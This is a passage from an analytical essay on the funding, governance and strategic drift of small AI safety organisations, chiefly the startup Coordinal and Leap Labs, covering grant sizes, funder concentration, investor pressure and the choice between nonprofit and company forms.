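Mehta is reliable on the dates, the sums and his own decisions. He showed his account to both former partners before publishing it, which makes serious errors about these less likely, but he chose not to explain the splits, and Thibodeau doesn't seem to have given his own version. The causes of the failure are harder to establish. Mehta blames the funders, the market, the AI companies, his ego and his habit of taking on too much. Any of these could have made a small startup fail, and one case isn't enough to tell which did. Some of his explanations are still convincing because other evidence supports them.

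He argues that a grant too small for the work may be worse than none, since it keeps a founder trying without paying for what they need to succeed. More than half of the $125,000 was needed for computing and contractors. Half would have left $62,500, which pays two people about $5,200 a month for six months. That is close to the smaller personal grants of 2023 and doesn't cover much in the Bay Area. *There should be more alignment-driven startups* similarly complains that founders in this field raise too little money too late, and then spend time on fundraising that they could have spent on alignment.

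The team at EA Funds that replaced the Long-Term Future Fund thinks a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens, and that reliable early funding persuades people who would otherwise keep a safe job to try founding something. It expects most of these grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest.

Mehta's experience partly supports EA Funds' position. The RE-Bench results were the best evidence he ever produced, and they cost less than a quarter of what Coordinal raised. He now wishes he had run those experiments 6 to 10 months earlier and left the platform for later. A small grant can pay for one convincing test, and a founder who fails the test can stop without losing much. A small grant does more harm when it pays for a few months of living costs between applications, because the founder reaches the next deadline with nothing new to show.

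Luthien raised more than Coordinal and had only one founder to support, so its money covered more than a year. In mid-2025 it was still pursuing its original plan. The comparison fits Mehta's belief that founders need at least 6 to 12 months without fundraising, but it is limited because Luthien's later progress is unclear.

He complains that nonprofits have, in effect, one big funder to convince. Coordinal applied to at least five funders in 2025, but by 2026 its survival depended on Coefficient Giving. A dominant funder can also change an agenda without rejecting it. Mehta had wanted to build a general platform, but he wrote a budget for replication because the funder might support that. The founders had already described their work differently for someone else. In *Assuring Trustworthy Reasoning of Automated AI Safety Research*, Thibodeau presented the project as a way to make sure people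 could trust the reasoning of AI systems that do safety research. Any applicant emphasizes what the reader cares about, but a small team may then have to do the work it described.

Newer arrangements may make one funder's refusal matter less. *Closing the LTFF* describes how Lightcone Commons divides money among projects. Evaluators rank the applicants, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. Donors who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For a $400,000 project, a donor giving away $6 million would pay $300,000 and one giving away $2 million would pay $100,000. Companies can apply, and the organizers plan a new round about every three months.

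How much it helps to have several donors depends on whether they judge projects independently. Suppose each of five funders has a 20 percent chance of supporting a project. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 67 percent, but if they all follow the same evaluator, it is still 20 percent. Lightcone Commons's donors also include Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving.

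Having several funders causes delays of its own. In the comments on *Don't default to nonprofit*, Carol's argument for companies, Austin Chen of Manifund complained of "funder chicken", in which two funders each ask why the other isn't paying while the applicant waits for weeks or months. A grantmaker at Longview, which advises large donors, thought this would matter less as more money arrived, and that there may never have been a better time to found an ambitious nonprofit. Carol was less sure, because she suspected that fear of supporting bad projects held funders back more than lack of money did. Coefficient Giving's rejection of Mehta fits her suspicion, because it turned him down for having too little research experience, which more money wouldn't have changed.

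### What investors and AI companies did to the plan

Companies have to convince customers or investors. Mehta and the other safety founders at his accelerator concluded that a startup must give up much of its safety vision to attract strong investment. He thinks most of the safety work investors will fund is security software, which sits between an AI model and its users to block attacks or monitor the model. Coordinal moved in that direction when it started building oversight tools.

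Even supporters of safety companies often choose examples of this kind. *AI safety needs startups* mentions monitoring in sensitive industries, catching jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and repeatedly testing models. One reply to Thibodeau praised the companies Haize Labs and Gray Swan AI for making models harder to jailbreak. Such products may well make AI safer, but a founder whose agenda has no obvious buyer will feel pressure to replace it with one that has a clear market.

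Coordinal's subject, automated research, made the problem worse. Oliver Habryka, replying to Thibodeau, thought that most startups were good for the world but that the harmful exceptions included those that speed up AI-driven research. Coordinal had planned for this danger by offering its system only to alignment researchers it had vetted. Those researchers were few, and many lived on grants. The richest customers would have been companies developing more capable AI, and selling to them would have defeated the purpose of the restriction. *The case for AGI safety products* argues that automated safety research needs companies because it needs scale, but the easiest way for Coordinal to reach that scale would have been to drop the restriction that made its work a safety project.

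AI companies also overtook Coordinal's tools. Claude Code made one of Mehta's early systems unnecessary and later included much of what another did. Newer models matched or beat his RE-Bench results without his software. The founders had expected better models to make their tools more useful. This was true for a while, but better models also needed less help from outside tools. This is strong evidence against building general research software in competition with AI companies, but much weaker evidence against pursuing research that those companies have no plans to do.

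It is hard to say whether Coordinal's agenda survived. AI companies are working on automated research, including automated alignment research, so work on the broad subject continues without Mehta. But he specifically wanted to give safety researchers an advantage, and a coding tool that anyone can buy doesn't do that.

Mehta wonders whether he needed an organization at all. He was managing it, doing research and building cloud infrastructure, which he regarded as three jobs. He estimated that the work would have cost nearly $1 million a year at industry rates. Both splits took time and money to settle because he and his partners had to agree on who owned the work and what pay was fair. He got his best results when working alone, and a personal grant could have covered the computing.

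Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, thought that working at an organization was generally more productive than independent research, but he meant joining an existing one. Mehta tried this too, but didn't get past the work trial at METR. Mehta's doubts about founding an organization seem right, at least for the RE-Bench experiments. A year's grant with a computing budget would have let him do them sooner and with far less administration.

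### Leap Labs and scientific discovery

Jessica Rumbelow's company, Leap Labs, changed direction and survived. When it introduced itself in 2023, it planned to build a "universal interpretability engine" that would take any AI model, ideally with its training data, and produce a readable account of what the model had learned. The company hoped to find failures in powerful models, encourage caution, and eventually have every leading AI lab use its system. It called AI for scientific progress "an important side quest".

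Leap was a company from the beginning. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow*, a summary of Leap's first grant by the team that made it, says commercial applications were meant to sustain long-term research. Venture capital followed that $195,000 grant. Extruct AI's *Leap Laboratories Analysis* reports a $3 million investment led by the venture firm Speedinvest. Extruct AI collects its data automatically, and at least the date it gives for the round looks doubtful, because January 1, 2023 is more than three months before the grant. If the sum is right, investors gave Leap about 15 times as much as its first charitable funder.

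Scientific discovery has since become Leap's main business. MATS's *Jessica Rumbelow* describes Leap as a venture-funded startup that uses interpretability "for knowledge discovery". *The Discovery Engine* presents the company's product, which trains a model on a scientific dataset and then examines the model to find patterns that people have missed. Leap says this works with only hundreds of samples. Suppose a battery maker has tested 300 recipes. A model might learn to predict which batteries last longest, and interpretability might reveal that temperature affects the model's predictions only when a certain additive is present. The battery maker could then test that relationship in the laboratory.

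Leap's methods overlap with those of the original agenda, but the purpose is different. AI safety researchers examine a model because they worry about what it will do. Leap examines models it has trained itself, which nobody fears, because they might reveal something about batteries or crops. Better methods for one purpose could help with the other, but Leap no longer seems to be trying mainly to find out whether powerful AI systems are safe. Judged by whether people still work on its original question, most of the safety agenda has ended inside the company, even though its founder never left.

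Rumbelow may have made the change to return to what interested her most, not because of investors. She became interested in interpretability in 2019, when she was building AI systems for pathology and found that they had sometimes learned things she didn't know. In Leap Labs' *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence*, she wrote that for her the real promise of AI is much faster scientific discovery, including better medicine and longer lives.

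The prospect of paying customers still made that choice easier. In its profile as a startup contestant at the AI Conference, Leap wrote that research teams lose trillions because they can't fully explore their data. It claimed two new discoveries, 11 scientific collaborations and negotiations for its first industry pilot. A company with a dataset might pay for help exploring it. It is harder to name a customer for public demonstrations that powerful AI models are fragile, since the models' developers may not welcome them and most of the people they would protect would never pay.

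Commercial money can also keep an agenda going when the research and the product need the same thing. Lee Sharkey took his work on parameter decomposition from Apollo to Goodfire and is still trying to understand what happens inside neural networks, whereas Leap largely left its original question. Goodfire has a business reason to support this research because it sells explanations of AI models. The agenda is still exposed to a change in company strategy, and because Sharkey is still there, his move doesn't show whether it could survive without him.

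### Who can redirect the research

An organization's legal form affects how it can raise money and determines who can replace the founder or change the research plan. The table describes the usual American arrangements, which charters and contracts can alter.

| | Nonprofit | Ordinary company | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | Usually the existing board | Shareholders | Shareholders |
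| What directors must consider | The charitable purpose | The interests of the company and its shareholders | Shareholders' interests and a stated public benefit |
| Can it sell shares? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main outside pressure | Large donors | Investors and customers | Investors and customers |

In an ordinary company, founders keep control as long as they hold most of the votes. If they sell a fifth of the company in each of three funding rounds, they still own 51 percent, but a fourth round takes them down to 41 percent. Investors often get board seats or a veto over major decisions well before that. At Coordinal, the two founders each owned half, so neither could outvote the other. If they disagreed about direction, they had to reach agreement or split.

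The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests against the benefit named in its charter. Carol thinks this helps to shield a company from investors, though it does little to guarantee legally that the benefit will come first. In Delaware, shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, but members of the public can't. Shareholders can also vote to change the charter. A board seat for an independent director, such as Apollo's, adds protection for the mission beyond what the law provides.

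Even a strong charter usually protects a purpose much broader than one agenda. If Coordinal had promised in its charter to speed up AI safety research, the founders could have switched from automated experiments to oversight tools without breaking that promise. A nonprofit can't pay profits to owners, but its board can likewise replace a theory project with an evaluation project if both serve the charity's purpose.

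Carol still thinks founders choose nonprofits too readily. She advises them to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay. Donors in the top American tax bracket can give about 59 percent more if their gifts are deductible, but she argues that a 10 percent better chance of growing tenfold is worth more. She is right on average, since a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold raises the expected size by 90 percent, but nine companies in ten would lose the tax advantage without getting that growth. The bet is reasonable for an investor with many companies, but worse for a researcher who has only one agenda and mainly needs it to last.

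Manifund goes further than Carol and encourages founders at its new incubator to form companies. It points out that charities can buy services from companies and invest in them, so a company doesn't have to depend on ordinary venture capital. The donor who rescued Coordinal in 2025 did much the same by buying a SAFE.

A restricted grant, which the recipient has to spend on the project the funder named, may be the closest thing to legal protection for a single research question. A donor can attach similar terms when paying a company for research. Such terms would stop a new director, or a founder who has lost interest, from using the money for something more popular. They would also make it harder to drop an agenda that isn't working. Once the money runs out, the organization can turn to whatever the next funder wants.
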